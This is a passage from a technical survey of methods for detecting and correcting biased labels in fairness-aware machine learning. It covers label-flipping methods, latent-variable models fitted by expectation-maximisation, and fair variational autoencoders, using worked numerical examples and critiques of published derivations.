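These gains are clear, but it is uncertain how much CLIP contributed to them. When Zhang and colleagues replaced CLIP with a predictor that was right only 55% of the time, the method still reached 86.4% with 20% errors. Such a predictor can provide little information about which labels are wrong. CLIP's accuracy on a second set of faces also fell from 90.8% to 83.2% as the error rate rose. CLIP does not train on the flipped labels, so its accuracy should not have fallen if the test labels stayed the same.

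The method assumes that ideal labels are independent of the group, which is strange for make-up, since it is visible and surely more common among women. With 20% label errors, the true positive rates for the two sexes still differed by 38 points, so the classifier did not recognise make-up equally well in both, even though the parity gap was smaller.

### Flipping labels until the groups match

Flipping a suspect label, unlike removing it, keeps the person in the data. *Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) trains an ensemble of classifiers on the recorded labels, optionally leaving the group out of the inputs. It then ranks the labels that the ensemble contradicts by margin, which measures how strongly the ensemble contradicts them. It goes down this list, flipping a label only if that brings the groups' shares of positive labels closer together, and stops when it reaches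 a parity target, a maximum number of flips or a minimum margin.

An earlier method, OBNC, uses the same ranking but ignores parity. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023) compared it with five other correction methods on standard data sets in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*. OBNC restored more of the original labels than any other method, but models trained on its output hardly differed from models trained on the noisy labels. One likely reason is that OBNC changes labels to match the predictions of a classifier trained on the noisy data, so the next classifier has little new to learn.

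The test of Fair-OBNC used applications for bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent. The researchers shuffled the applicants' ages, which made fraud equally common among people under 50 and people 50 or over, and then flipped labels only in the older group. The groups are about the same size, so a flip rate of 20% leaves 90% of all labels correct. Fair-OBNC raised this to 92.3%, averaged over 50 random settings, while OBNC lowered it to 81.2%.

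The overall figure doesn't show how the rare fraud labels changed. Among older applicants, the share of honest people labeled as fraudsters fell from 20% to 11%, but the share of fraudsters labeled as honest rose from 20% to 40%. Among younger applicants, whose labels had all been correct, 3.7% of honest people were now labeled as fraudsters.

Sulaiman and Roy (2025), in *GFLC*, add a graph to this approach. Their method trains a classifier on the recorded labels, links each person to the ten people with the most similar features, and gives each label the score

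0.2(1 − M) + 0.6L + 0.2ΔDP.

The confidence term M measures how far the predicted probability lies outside a middle range. Because the score uses 1 − M, it is higher for people whose predicted probability is in or near that range, whereas confident learning flags a label when the classifier confidently predicts a different one. The graph term L adds up the weights of a person's links to neighbours with a different label, and links to closer neighbours start with larger weights. ΔDP is the improvement in parity from flipping the label.

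Before computing L, GFLC adjusts the links twice using Ricci flow, which should strengthen links within clusters and weaken those between them. With the printed formula, however, if two people each have nine other links and the link between them is 1.5 times as heavy as each of those, one adjustment removes practically all of its weight. A person's closest neighbour can therefore have practically no effect on L. Sulaiman and Roy also note that people in sparse minority regions have more neighbours with different labels, and so get higher values of L. As with confident learning, unusual people are therefore more likely to look mislabelled.

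They repeated the bank account test with errors in both labels of the older group:

| Flip rate in the older group | AUC, GFLC | AUC, Fair-OBNC |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| 10% | 0.843 | 0.783 |
| 20% | 0.799 | 0.752 |

The comparison gives GFLC an advantage, because its results come from one chosen setting and those of Fair-OBNC are averages over 50 random ones. It also leaves out a model trained on uncorrected labels. In the original Fair-OBNC test, such a model caught slightly more fraud than Fair-OBNC did. GFLC's predictions were close to parity at every cut-off, but the ages were shuffled, so any classifier that ignores age will satisfy parity on the test data.

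A more basic problem is that parity requires equal rates but does not specify what the rate should be. When 20% of older applicants' labels are flipped, about 21% of them have a fraud label, compared with 1% of younger applicants, and the average is 11%. GFLC aims to bring both groups within a twentieth of this average. To do so, it must change honest labels to fraud labels for a number of people equal to about 9% of the younger group. Only about 0.2% of older applicants are fraudsters with an honest label, so nearly all of these flips create new errors. In the running example, a strict version of the rule would give both groups 400 positives by adding 100 in B and removing 100 correct ones from A.

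### When the bias is consistent

Under group-dependent noise, wrong labels are scattered among the correct labels of similar people, so a classifier's predictions can differ from them. Suppose instead that B's 200 wrong labels all belong to graduates of one college, whom employers always rejected. A classifier trained on these records will predict a negative for them with near certainty, and a filter will keep all 200 labels. If one employer had hired one of these graduates, the filter would probably delete that correct positive. A graph has the same weakness, because the graduates' nearest neighbours are likely to be each other. The old troponin test made errors of this kind.

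*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) tests how well confident learning detects a bias as it becomes more consistent. The labels were outlines in 30,000 photographs of faces, and the researchers shrank the outlines for a growing share of the women. The suspected error rate for women rose from 3.1% with no shrinking to 9.3% with a quarter of the outlines shrunk and 15.0% with half, while the rate for men stayed near 3%. But when the researchers shrank all of the women's outlines, the signal weakened, because the model had learned to draw small outlines for women. They call this a fundamental limitation of auditing without correct labels.

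The share of labels suspected of being wrong can also differ between groups for other reasons. In photographs of skin lesions, the suspected error rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before the researchers added any errors. The outlines for darker skin may be worse, or the images may be harder for the model.

A designer also cannot safely check the result against labels cleaned in the same way. In the 2023 comparison by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, doing so tended to overstate the AUC for three of the six methods, and it slightly understated discrimination for the same three at high noise rates.

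An outside predictor avoids the problem only if its own errors do not depend on the group. If a designer flips every label that the predictor contradicts, the labels will have the predictor's error rates. A predictor that misses 40% of B's ideal positives would leave B with 200 missed positives, as many as before, though they might be different people. CLIP may not meet this condition, since its true positive rates for the two sexes in CelebA differed by 32 points.

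The outside information can also be a set of correct labels. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) estimates how much each training example raises the model's loss on the test examples the model gets wrong. In a data set of handwritten 4s and 9s, 20% of the 9s were relabeled "4", and a cut-off on this score found almost 90% of the wrong labels while flagging only 0.4% of the others. The separation was weaker on chest X-rays. These flips were random within a class, and the method needs correct test labels. Otherwise, some of the model's correct predictions would count as mistakes, which would raise the scores of the training examples that led to them.

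## The view that the ideal label is a hidden variable to be inferred

A filter compares each label with the prediction of a classifier trained on the same records. Another approach is to model how the whole data set, including the ideal labels, might have arisen, and then calculate each person's probability of being an ideal positive. The ideal label is then a latent variable, which is part of the model but does not appear in the data. *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck, 2021) gives a simple and complete version of this approach.

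### One hidden decision and two assumptions

Their model has four variables, and arrows show which ones influence which:

a → x ← y and a → ỹ ← y.

The group and the ideal label both shape a person's features, and both shape the recorded label. No arrow connects a with y, or x with ỹ. The joint distribution is therefore a product of four factors:

P(x, a, ỹ, y) = P(a) · P(y) · P(x | a, y) · P(ỹ | a, y).

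The last factor is the group's transition matrix.

Suppose ỹ records whether an employer invited an applicant to an interview, and y is whether a fair employer would have. The first assumption is that y is independent of a, so a fair employer would invite the same share of each group. Any gap between the groups in recorded invitations must then come from errors. The second assumption, which underlies group-dependent noise, is that ỹ is independent of x given y and a. The employer is then equally likely to overlook each deserving applicant from a given group, which is false if the employer rejects everyone from one college.

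The features can differ between groups in any way. For example, women and men might hold different degrees, as long as the same share of each group deserves an interview.

### What a negative record implies

Take the version of the running example in which the features only divide each group into two halves. Of B's ideal positives, 80% are in the upper half, compared with 20% of its ideal negatives. Consider a member of B in the upper half who has a negative record. Multiplying the factors of the model (and leaving out P(a), which is the same in both cases) gives

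ideal positive: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16
ideal negative: 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.10.

By Bayes' rule, the chance that this person is an ideal positive is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.10), or 62%. This is the posterior probability, because it takes the record into account. For someone in the lower half with a negative record it is 9%, and for anyone in B with a positive record it is 100%, because ε⁻(B) = 0. Without the features, it would equal the contamination rate β, 29%, for every recorded negative in B.

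### Expectation-maximisation

This calculation used flip rates that nobody has observed. Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a standard way to estimate such quantities when a variable is missing. It starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current guess to calculate each person's posterior. The maximisation step refits the model as if the posteriors were data, so a person with a posterior of 62% counts as 0.62 of an ideal positive and 0.38 of an ideal negative. Each round increases the model's likelihood, the probability it assigns to the observed data, until the likelihood stops rising.

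The procedure is easiest to follow when the flip rates are known and only B's share of ideal positives is missing. Start by believing the records, with a share of 30%. The posterior for a recorded negative is then

0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) = 0.15,

so B has about 300 + 700 × 0.15, or 402, ideal positives. The next rounds give 449 and 472, and the number approaches the correct 500.

In the full model, the flip rates and the distribution of the features are unknown too, and the algorithm re-estimates them in each round. The maximisation step uses a single share of ideal positives for both groups, which enforces the first assumption.

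### Why the model is a probabilistic circuit

The factor P(x | a, y) covers many features, so it needs its own model. Choi and colleagues want that model to be accurate because a guarantee of parity is only as reliable as the model it is based on. In their example, a classifier's average prediction is 0.65 in one group and 0.52 in the other. A model that wrongly assumes a feature is evenly spread in both groups gives an average of 0.55 for both, which makes the classifier look fair.

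The model is a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products. Each input is the distribution of a single variable. A product node multiplies the distributions of separate sets of variables, and a sum node takes a weighted average of several distributions. If the network obeys certain structural rules, a computer can find the probability of any combination of values, even with some features missing, in time proportional to the size of the network. General Bayesian networks can take far longer, and generative adversarial networks may provide no explicit likelihood.

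The top of the circuit has four branches, one for each combination of group and ideal label. Within each branch, x and ỹ have separate parts, which enforces the second assumption. A search algorithm builds the part for x from the data, starting with a simple tree and splitting it where the features depend on each other most.

### Why the records do not settle the answer

Choi and colleagues call the second assumption crucial. They explain that without it, the real joint distribution is not identifiable from data in which y is completely hidden, because many different models of y produce the same distribution of x, a and ỹ. The learner might even return a model in which, as they put it, the hidden decision is always 1.

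Even with both assumptions, some ambiguity remains, because swapping the two values of y throughout the model leaves the likelihood unchanged but reverses every prediction. Choi and colleagues therefore start EM from y = ỹ rather than from random values, on the grounds that the fair decision should stay as close to the recorded one as fairness allows. If the flip rates started at exactly zero, every posterior would equal the recorded label and the rates would never change, so the program presumably starts them slightly above zero.

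This starting point rules out the reversed model, but it doesn't always lead to the right one. All three of these models fit the records in the example with two halves perfectly:

| Model | Share of ideal positives | ε⁺(A) | ε⁻(A) | ε⁺(B) | ε⁻(B) | Posterior, B's upper half, negative record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 62% |
| Features reveal y | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 100% |
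| Errors in both groups | 40% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0 | 31% |

If EM starts with small, equal flip rates, it moves towards a model like the third. Its first estimate of the common share is close to the average of the recorded shares, 40%. It then attributes A's surplus to undeserved positives and B's shortage to missed positives, although all of A's labels are correct.

The records can at least show that the two assumptions are wrong. *How to be fair?* derives a range for the common share p from each group's records:

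1 − P(ỹ = 0 | a) / max P(ỹ = 0 | x, a) ≤ p ≤ P(ỹ = 1 | a) / max P(ỹ = 1 | x, a),

where each maximum is over all values of x. If the ranges for the two groups do not overlap, no flip rates can explain the data. In one of its toy data sets, every man with a doctorate has a positive label and every man with only a bachelor's degree has a negative one. The men's labels must then be correct, which puts p at 71%, but the women's records allow at most 41%. In the example with two halves the ranges do overlap, and any share from 37.5% to 62.5% fits.

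A single feature with two values is an especially hard case. With many features and a simple structure among them, fewer models fit.

### Simulated errors and real records

Choi and colleagues simulated data with 10 to 30 features besides the group. Half of each group had positive ideal labels. The flip rates were ε⁺ = 0.2 and ε⁻ = 0.1 in the minority, and ε⁺ = 0.1 and ε⁻ = 0.4 in the majority. The latent model was about 17 points more accurate than a logistic regression with a fairness constraint when both were measured against the ideal labels.

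Runs that started from y = ỹ estimated flip rates very close to the true ones. Some runs with random starts swapped the two values of y in the majority group only, so that "positive" meant opposite things in the two groups. The first assumption does not rule out this swap when exactly half of each group are ideal positives. The log-likelihood was also of little help in detecting it. With 10 features, it averaged −7.022 for runs that started from y = ỹ and −7.024 for those with random starts.

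The tests on real data had no ideal labels, so accuracy there means agreement with the records. The gap is the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities:

| Data set | Latent model: accuracy / gap | Circuit with no hidden label: accuracy / gap | Jiang and Nachum's weights: accuracy / gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 88.1% / 0.9 points | 87.7% / 2.4 points | 88.2% / 4.9 points |
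| Adult | 82.2% / 2.8 points | 83.1% / 8.4 points | 80.3% / 0.7 points |
| German credit | 64.7% / 5.6 points | 68.0% / 5.0 points | 71.5% / 3.8 points |

The latent model did well on COMPAS and Adult. On the German data it agreed with the records less often than a rule that predicts the more common label for everyone, though Choi and colleagues consider the results for this small data set too noisy to compare. An older latent model, which treats the features as independent given the group and the ideal label, reached only 63.4% on Adult, with a gap of 13.2 points. This result supports Choi and colleagues' case for a more flexible model of the features.

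The estimated flip rates are harder to accept. On Adult, the model estimated that about 60% of the women whose ideal label is positive have a negative label. But Adult's labels come from incomes, which the data may record correctly. About 11% of the women have a positive label. If 60% of those who should have one don't, the ideal share is about 27%, slightly above the 24% of all people in the data with a positive label. The estimate is roughly what the parity assumption requires given the difference in incomes, so it isn't independent evidence that the labels are wrong.

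### Cleaning and auditing with the inferred labels

*A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias* (Anchlia and Choi, 2023 workshop paper) uses the posteriors from this model in three ways. The first method draws a new label for each person at random, with the posterior as the probability of a positive. The second assigns a positive whenever the posterior is at least one half. The third leaves the labels unchanged and counts each person as partly positive and partly negative when calculating error rates.

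Even when the posteriors are exactly right, random labels or weights are better for an audit, while a cut-off gives more accurate individual labels. In the example with two halves, a cut-off of one half turns all 260 negative labels in B's upper half into positives. B then has 140 wrong labels instead of 200, but it has 560 positives. An auditor who used these labels to evaluate h*, which accepts the upper half, would find a TPR of 0.89 and an FPR of zero in B, when the true rates are 0.80 and 0.20. Random labels would give the correct rates on average but leave about 196 labels wrong.

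Cleaning labels with the wrong posteriors can introduce errors. Under the third model in the earlier table, the cut-off would correct no labels in B and remove 100 correct positives from A.

Anchlia and Choi tested the methods on simulated data from the same source. With 10, 20 and 30 features, the inferred labels were right for 90%, 94% and 94% of people. By the flip rates above, the recorded labels would be right for about 78%. They then trained logistic regressions on each kind of label and measured accuracy and the equalised-odds gap against the ideal labels:

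| Features | Recorded labels | Inferred labels | Ideal labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.6% / 51 points | 72.0% / 23 points | 72.1% / 21 points |
| 20 | 72.2% / 41 points | 79.8% / 14 points | 79.8% / 13 points |
| 30 | 71.9% / 47 points | 81.4% / 15 points | 81.3% / 15 points |

Training on the inferred labels was almost as good as training on the ideal ones. Sampled labels also improved an audit that compared a model trained on the recorded labels with one trained on the ideal labels. With 10 features, the model trained on recorded labels wrongly appeared more accurate when both were scored against the recorded labels, at 64% to 61%. When both were scored against the sampled labels, the model trained on ideal labels was ahead, at 71% to 61%. These results are excellent, but the simulated data satisfied both of the inference model's assumptions.

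The inferred labels matched the recorded ones for 98% of people in COMPAS and 97% in Adult, so the method changed few labels, but these figures cannot show whether the changes were right. For logistic regression trained on Adult's recorded labels, the estimated equal-opportunity gap was 39 points with sampled labels and 46 points with weights, although both should estimate the same quantity. In the simulation with 10 features, the two estimates were within half a point of each other. One likely explanation for the difference in Adult is that the weighted method divides by the model's common share of ideal positives, and this share does not match the labels inferred for each group.

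The paper's introductory example also falls outside the model, because its label errors depend on the features. In one group, a third of the ideal positives with one feature value are labeled negative, but none of those with the other value are.

Anchlia and Choi also independently find the false step in Lemma 1 of Wang and colleagues.

### Flip rates from outside the data

*BaBE* (Binkyte, Gorla and Palamidessi, 2023) criticises the older latent model for imposing parity as a kind of "self-fulfilling prophecy". The objection applies equally to the model of Choi and colleagues. Health needs, for instance, can really differ between groups. The *BaBE* method also combines Bayes' rule with EM. It allows the hidden variable to depend on the group, but it needs an outside estimate of how the recorded variable depends on the hidden one in each group. When the variables have only two possible values,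 the method reduces to the calculation above that raised B's share from 30% to 50%.

An outside estimate may be worth obtaining because it can be reused. Binkyte and colleagues give the example of a cough, which is more likely to mean lung cancer in a polluted town than in a clean one. The chance that a patient with lung cancer coughs may be the same in both towns, so doctors could measure it in one and use it in the other.

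*ProbLog4Fairness*, from late 2025, also takes the flip rates from background knowledge or from a small sample with both kinds of label. It warns that if the rates are learned together with the classifier, no single classifier is best. The user writes the suspected errors as rules in a logic programming language, for example that a creditworthy applicant from a poor neighbourhood has a 10% chance of being refused. If the rules contain one flip rate for each kind of error in each group, training a neural network through them is the forward correction that Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi use. The rules can also describe several sources of error at once.

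In simulations with a bias probability of 0.3, the classifier was most accurate when the program used the correct probability, and small errors in it did little harm. A harder test used the school grades data, in which the biased labels are guesses by annotators whom researchers had primed against male students. The method predicted the students' real results better than the other fairness methods in the comparison, and did better still when the program assumed that no failing student had been labelled a pass. Only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed, which may have been too few to estimate the rate of that error well enough to help.

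The last test used CelebA photographs, with labels for whether a person's mouth is slightly open. Errors in these labels were related to smiling, high cheekbones and blurriness. Correcting for all three attributes together gave clearly better predictions than correcting for any one of them, so a model with a single group variable would have missed part of the bias.

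## Learning a fair representation and the ideal label together

Choi and colleagues infer a hidden label but leave people's features unchanged, so their method produces no representation that other developers could reuse. Zhang and colleagues (2022, preprint; 2023, conference paper) instead train one neural network to find the representation and the label together.

The network learns two representations of each person. The fair one, z, should hold what matters for the task, and the sensitive one, s, gathers the information about the group. The network predicts the recorded label from each representation separately. If s alone predicts a person's recorded label well, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that prejudice influenced the label.

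### Variational autoencoders and the information bottleneck

In a variational autoencoder, an encoder network turns a person's features x into a mean and a spread for each number in the representation, and the program draws z at random from the resulting bell curves. A decoder network then calculates how probable x is given z. As Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, explain, training maximises

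E[log p(x | z)] − KL[q(z | x) ‖ p(z)],

where q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for this person, p(z) is a fixed standard distribution (the prior), and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The expected log-probability is high when the decoder can rebuild x from z, and the divergence is the price of storing details. A number with mean 0 and spread 1 costs nothing and reveals nothing about the person, while one with mean 1 and spread 0.5 costs 0.82 nats. The whole expression is never greater than log p(x), so raising it tends to raise the likelihood of the data. Kingma and Welling describe this as a relative of expectation-maximisation, in which a single encoder supplies approximate posteriors for everyone.

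*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) looks for a short code for one variable that preserves as much information as possible about another. For features x, a code z and a label, it maximises the information z carries about the label minus β times the information z carries about x. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) made this method usable in neural networks by replacing both quantities with computable bounds. On handwritten digits, setting β to 0.001 reduced the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%. When β exceeded about 0.01, the error rate rose sharply because the code then held less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart.

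### Two earlier fair autoencoders

Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, give the group a to both the encoder and the decoder. The decoder then doesn't need z to tell it which group a person belongs to, so the encoder can leave this out. But z can still differ between groups, especially if the label does, because training also makes z predict the label. They therefore add a penalty called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

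‖average of ψ(z) in A − average of ψ(z) in B‖²,

where ψ turns z into a list of other numbers. If ψ(z) were just z, the penalty would compare only the averages. It would miss the difference between a group split evenly between z = 0 and z = 1 and a group with z = 0.5 throughout. Louizos and colleagues use 500 random cosine functions, which can pick up such differences. The penalty is still in use: *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) adds it to a small variational autoencoder to make a hidden variable independent of the group.

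This model can also fill in missing labels with its own predictions from z. But it uses every existing label unchanged, so it trains on biased records.

*Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) aims to make one representation work for several sensitive attributes, such as sex, race and age. The encoder reads only x and produces z along with one extra number per attribute, which is the model's predicted log-odds for that attribute. A penalty makes these numbers independent of z and of each other, so a user who needs fairness with respect to sex and age can drop those two numbers and keep the rest. Only the later training of a classifier uses task labels.

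### The 2023 model step by step

Zhang and colleagues (2023) keep the division into z and s but don't require each number in s to match one attribute. They add a latent label, which they write as y. Here it is y′, to distinguish the network's estimate from the real ideal label y. Training repeats these steps:

1. The encoder reads x and draws z and s. It doesn't receive a, so whatever s contains comes from the features.
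2. One decoder predicts a from s, and another rebuilds x from z and s together.
3. A discriminator, a separate network, estimates how strongly z and s depend on each other.
4. A small network computes the probability of each value of y′ from z.
5. One decoder predicts the recorded label ỹ from y′, and another predicts it from s.

All the parts except the discriminator, which has its own task, learn together by maximising

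E[log p(x | z, s) + log p(a | s)] − KL[q(z, s | x) ‖ p(z, s)] − αI(z; s)
+ I(y′; ỹ) + βI(s; ỹ) − γI(y′; z).

The top line extends the ordinary autoencoder, and the bottom line is the information bottleneck with y′ as the code. (The weights α and β here have nothing to do with the contamination rates.)

Raising α makes z and s more independent, and raising β makes s a better predictor of the recorded label. Since z has to be independent of s, information in s should stay out of z, which is how the model is supposed to keep the bias away from the latent label. Raising γ limits how much information y′ can carry over from z, so that y′ doesn't copy z in full.

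The program can't compute the information terms exactly, so it uses bounds like those of Alemi and colleagues:

I(y′; ỹ) ≥ E[log p(ỹ | y′)] + H(ỹ)
I(y′; z) ≤ E[KL[q(y′ | z) ‖ p(y′)]].

The entropy H(ỹ) depends only on the data, so training can ignore it. The term for s has a similar bound, but the formula printed in the paper averages over labels that the decoder generates. As printed, it would reward confident predictions even when they contradict the records. The surrounding derivation makes clear that the average should be over the recorded labels.

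If s determines the group exactly, a z that is independent of s is also independent of the group. Because the network computes the latent label from z, the label has the same share of positives in both groups. Choi and colleagues explicitly assume this, but it is wrong if ideal positives are more common in one group. If s predicts the group imperfectly, some information about the group can remain in z even when the penalty is zero.

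The latent label y′ also differs from the posterior in Choi and colleagues' model because the network computes y′ from a person's features alone, while the posterior uses both the features and the recorded label. Two people with identical features therefore get the same probabilities on average, even if their recorded labels differ.

### How the discriminator measures dependence

The penalty αI(z; s) relies on a method from *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018). A discriminator receives real pairs, in which z and s belong to the same person, and fake pairs, made by shuffling the values among the people in a batch. It learns to estimate the probability d that a pair is real. The average of log[d/(1 − d)] over real pairs estimates the mutual information. If z and s are independent, shuffling makes no detectable difference, so d is one half and the estimate is zero.

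Zhang and colleagues describe a different procedure in the appendices of both papers. They draw the fake pairs from the priors, a normal distribution for z and a uniform one for s. With a perfect discriminator, the estimate is then

I(z; s) + KL[q(z) ‖ p(z)] + KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)].

This term still discourages dependence, since it is zero only if z and s are independent. But it also penalises any difference between either representation's distribution and its prior, which the autoencoder already does. Raising α to separate z from s therefore also pushes both towards their priors, and may lose useful information.

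A weak discriminator may miss dependence, so an estimate of zero doesn't prove that the two sides are independent. Even if they are, independence doesn't determine which information belongs on each side.

### The ideal label can end up in the sensitive representation

In the running example, suppose x reveals exactly each person's ideal label and group. Zhang and colleagues intend z to hold the ideal label and s to hold the group, but s could hold both and z neither. The two representations would still be independent, s would still predict the group, and together they would rebuild x equally well. If s has room for both, only the bottleneck terms distinguish the two arrangements.

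In one of their tests, Zhang and colleagues fixed γ at 0.5 and tried values of β from 0.1 to 0.7. With β = 0.5, the bottleneck terms come to the following, in bits:

| Arrangement | I(y′; ỹ) | I(s; ỹ) | I(y′; z) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal label in z, group in s | 0.61 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Both in s | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.36 |

The unwanted arrangement has the higher total. Making y′ a blurred copy of the ideal label reduces the penalty from I(y′; z), but raises the intended arrangement's total only from 0.13 to 0.14. Of the four values of β they tried (0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7), only 0.1 gives the intended arrangement the higher total in this example. Their reported latent labels are fairly accurate, so training evidently doesn't end up in the unwanted arrangement on their data. The objective doesn't prevent that outcome, but the starting point or the small size of s may.

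The weight γ can make it optimal for the latent label y′ to ignore z. With γ = 0.5, each bit that y′ takes from z must provide at least half a bit about the recorded label. That is possible when z reveals the ideal label exactly. In the version of the example where the features only divide each group into two halves, a latent label that identifies the half incurs a penalty of 0.5 and provides only 0.18 bits about the recorded label. A latent label that ignores z scores zero, and no other scores higher. Alemi and colleagues saw their codes collapse in a similar way once the weight passed a critical value. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found that γ made little difference, which suggests that their trained networks did not reach the optimum of the written objective.

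### Where the latent label draws the line

If γ is close to zero, the bottleneck can correct some of the bias that an ordinary classifier would learn. Suppose z holds each person's chance of being an ideal positive, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the earlier example. A classifier that fits the records from z alone then has a cut-off of 62.5%. The latent label instead splits people at the point that is most informative about the records, which is about 46% and much closer to the correct 50%.

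This success depends on how the chances are spread. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 50%, the most informative split would be at about 21%. The latent label would then be positive for more than half of the people, although every one of them is more likely to be an ideal negative than an ideal positive. The network can learn from the records which people are more likely to be positive, but I(y′; ỹ) can be high even when the split is in the wrong place.

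### No flip rate for each group

Zhang and colleagues (2023) state that the recorded label ỹ depends on both the ideal label and the sensitive information s. A single decoder that predicted ỹ from the latent label y′ and s together could represent this dependence, with a flip rate for each group. Their objective uses two separate decoders, so the model learns how often each latent label and each value of s lead to a positive record, but not how often each combination does.

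These separate rates are compatible with very different errors. Suppose that s holds only the group, that the groups are of equal size, and that half of each group are ideal positives. The table gives the chance of a positive record in two possible worlds:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal positive in A | 100% | 80% |
| Ideal negative in A | 0% | 20% |
| Ideal positive in B | 40% | 60% |
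| Ideal negative in B | 20% | 0% |

In both worlds, the record is positive for 70% of ideal positives, 10% of ideal negatives, 50% of A and 30% of B. The two decoders would therefore learn the same numbers. But in World 1 every label in A is correct, while in World 2 a fifth of them are wrong. Anyone auditing another classifier or correcting its loss would need to know which world the data came from.

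The 2023 model has no joint decoder, so it can't represent the difference between the two worlds. Adding one would not be enough by itself to find the flip rates, as Choi and colleagues' model shows. Zhang and colleagues present their method as suitable for both group-dependent and instance-dependent errors. It doesn't assume a particular transition matrix, but it also provides no estimate of how the errors arose.

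### Giving less weight to suspicious records

The 2022 preprint has almost the same architecture, but it also tries to judge individual records. A classifier f predicts the recorded label from z, and the loss for each person is

[1 − p(ỹ | s)] · ℓ(f(z), ỹ),

where p(ỹ | s) is the probability that the decoder for s gives to the label actually on record. If an employer rejected someone and s predicts that rejection with probability 0.9, the record gets a weight of 0.1. If s predicts it with probability 0.5, the weight is 0.5. Training therefore relies less on labels that the sensitive information can explain. The 2023 paper repeats this reasoning, but its objective contains no such weight.

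In the running example, the weights work well if s contains only the group. In B, 70% of the records are negative, so each negative gets a weight of 0.3 and each positive gets 0.7. The ratio of positive to negative weight is 7/3, the same factor that corrected B's labels under reweighting. Every record in A gets a weight of 0.5.

This works because, within each group, the recorded positives and the recorded negatives have the same total weight. In group B, 300 positives weighted at 0.7 and 700 negatives weighted at 0.3 each add up to 210. If the classifier's loss counts mistakes, minimising the weighted total amounts to minimising each group's balanced error, the measure that Menon and colleagues found to be safe under label errors. In the example with evenly spread chances, the weights move the cut-off from 62.5% to 50%.

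The cut-off is correct in that case because half of the people are ideal positives. When the groups' ideal labels are alike, the weighted classifier accepts everyone whose chance of being an ideal positive is above average. If only 10% of people were ideal positives, it would accept someone with a 15% chance. It would do so even if every label were correct. Correct negatives would have a weight of 0.1, because the group makes them easy to predict, and correct positives would have a weight of 0.9. A label that s predicts with probability 0.9 may result from prejudice or simply be the usual outcome in that group.

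Nor can the weights separate wrong labels from correct ones within a group if s contains only the group. In B, the 200 missed positives and the 500 ideal negatives all have negative records, and all get a weight of 0.3. To treat them differently, s would have to contain more about each person, but this can make the weights much worse:

| Type of record | Number of people | Weight if s holds the group | Weight if s also holds the ideal label |
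|---|---|---|---|
| Any record in A | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correct positive in B | 300 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Correct negative in B | 500 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Missed positive in B | 200 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Wrong labels make up 10% of the data. They get 6.5% of the total weight when s holds only the group, but 50% when s also holds the ideal label, because the correct labels are then the easiest to predict and so get the least weight. The better s predicts the recorded labels from task information, the more weight the errors get.

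The preprint's training loss includes a term, with weight β, that trains s to predict the recorded label. Zhang and colleagues advise raising β when many labels are unreliable. A higher β could help s capture the influence of prejudice, but it also favors including in s anything else that predicts the recorded label. A designer also needs some idea of how many labels are wrong to follow this advice.

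### The penalty that drops out of the preprint's loss

The preprint's network computes a proxy label y′, a single number, from z. Its bottleneck part starts as

λI(x; z, s) + I(s; y′) − βI(s; ỹ) − ξI(y′; ỹ),

which training should make as small as possible. The weight λ limits how much the two representations store about x, and ξ controls how closely the proxy follows the records. The term I(s; y′) penalises dependence between the proxy and the sensitive representation, and Zhang and colleagues include it to keep the proxy clean.

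They then rewrite the expression in a form that a program can compute. The compression term becomes the usual divergence from the prior, and the other three become

ξH(ỹ | y′) + βH(ỹ | s),

apart from a constant. These are the average losses of the two decoders that predict the record. Expanding −βI(s; ỹ) − ξI(y′; ỹ) gives exactly the same result, so the penalty I(s; y′) has disappeared. The new loss is equivalent to the original only if that penalty was already zero, which means that s and y′ were already independent.

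The appendix shows where it goes. The correct expansion is

I(s; y′) = I(y′; ỹ) − I(y′; ỹ | s) + I(s; y′ | ỹ).

The preprint omits the last term. In the running example, if y′ equals the ideal label and s equals the group, the two are independent, and the correct expansion gives 0.61 − 0.70 + 0.09 = 0 bits. Without the last term, the result is −0.09, which is impossible because mutual information can't be negative. The omitted term measures how strongly the group and the ideal label are connected among people with the same record. Label bias creates such a connection even when there is none overall. In the example, a person with a negative record has a 29% chance of being an ideal positive in B and no chance in A. The final step of the derivation also sets the rest of the expansion to zero.

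The damage is limited, because the network computes y′ from z. The proxy can't contain more information about s than z does, so

I(s; y′) ≤ I(s; z),

and the discriminator's penalty reduces the right-hand side. If z and s are fully independent, nothing is lost. If they are not, the preprint's loss has no second safeguard to keep the remaining sensitive information out of the proxy label.

### What makes a latent label positive

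In both the 2023 model and that of Choi and colleagues, the two values of the hidden label can be swapped without changing the objective if the prior gives them the same probability, so neither objective fully determines which value means positive.

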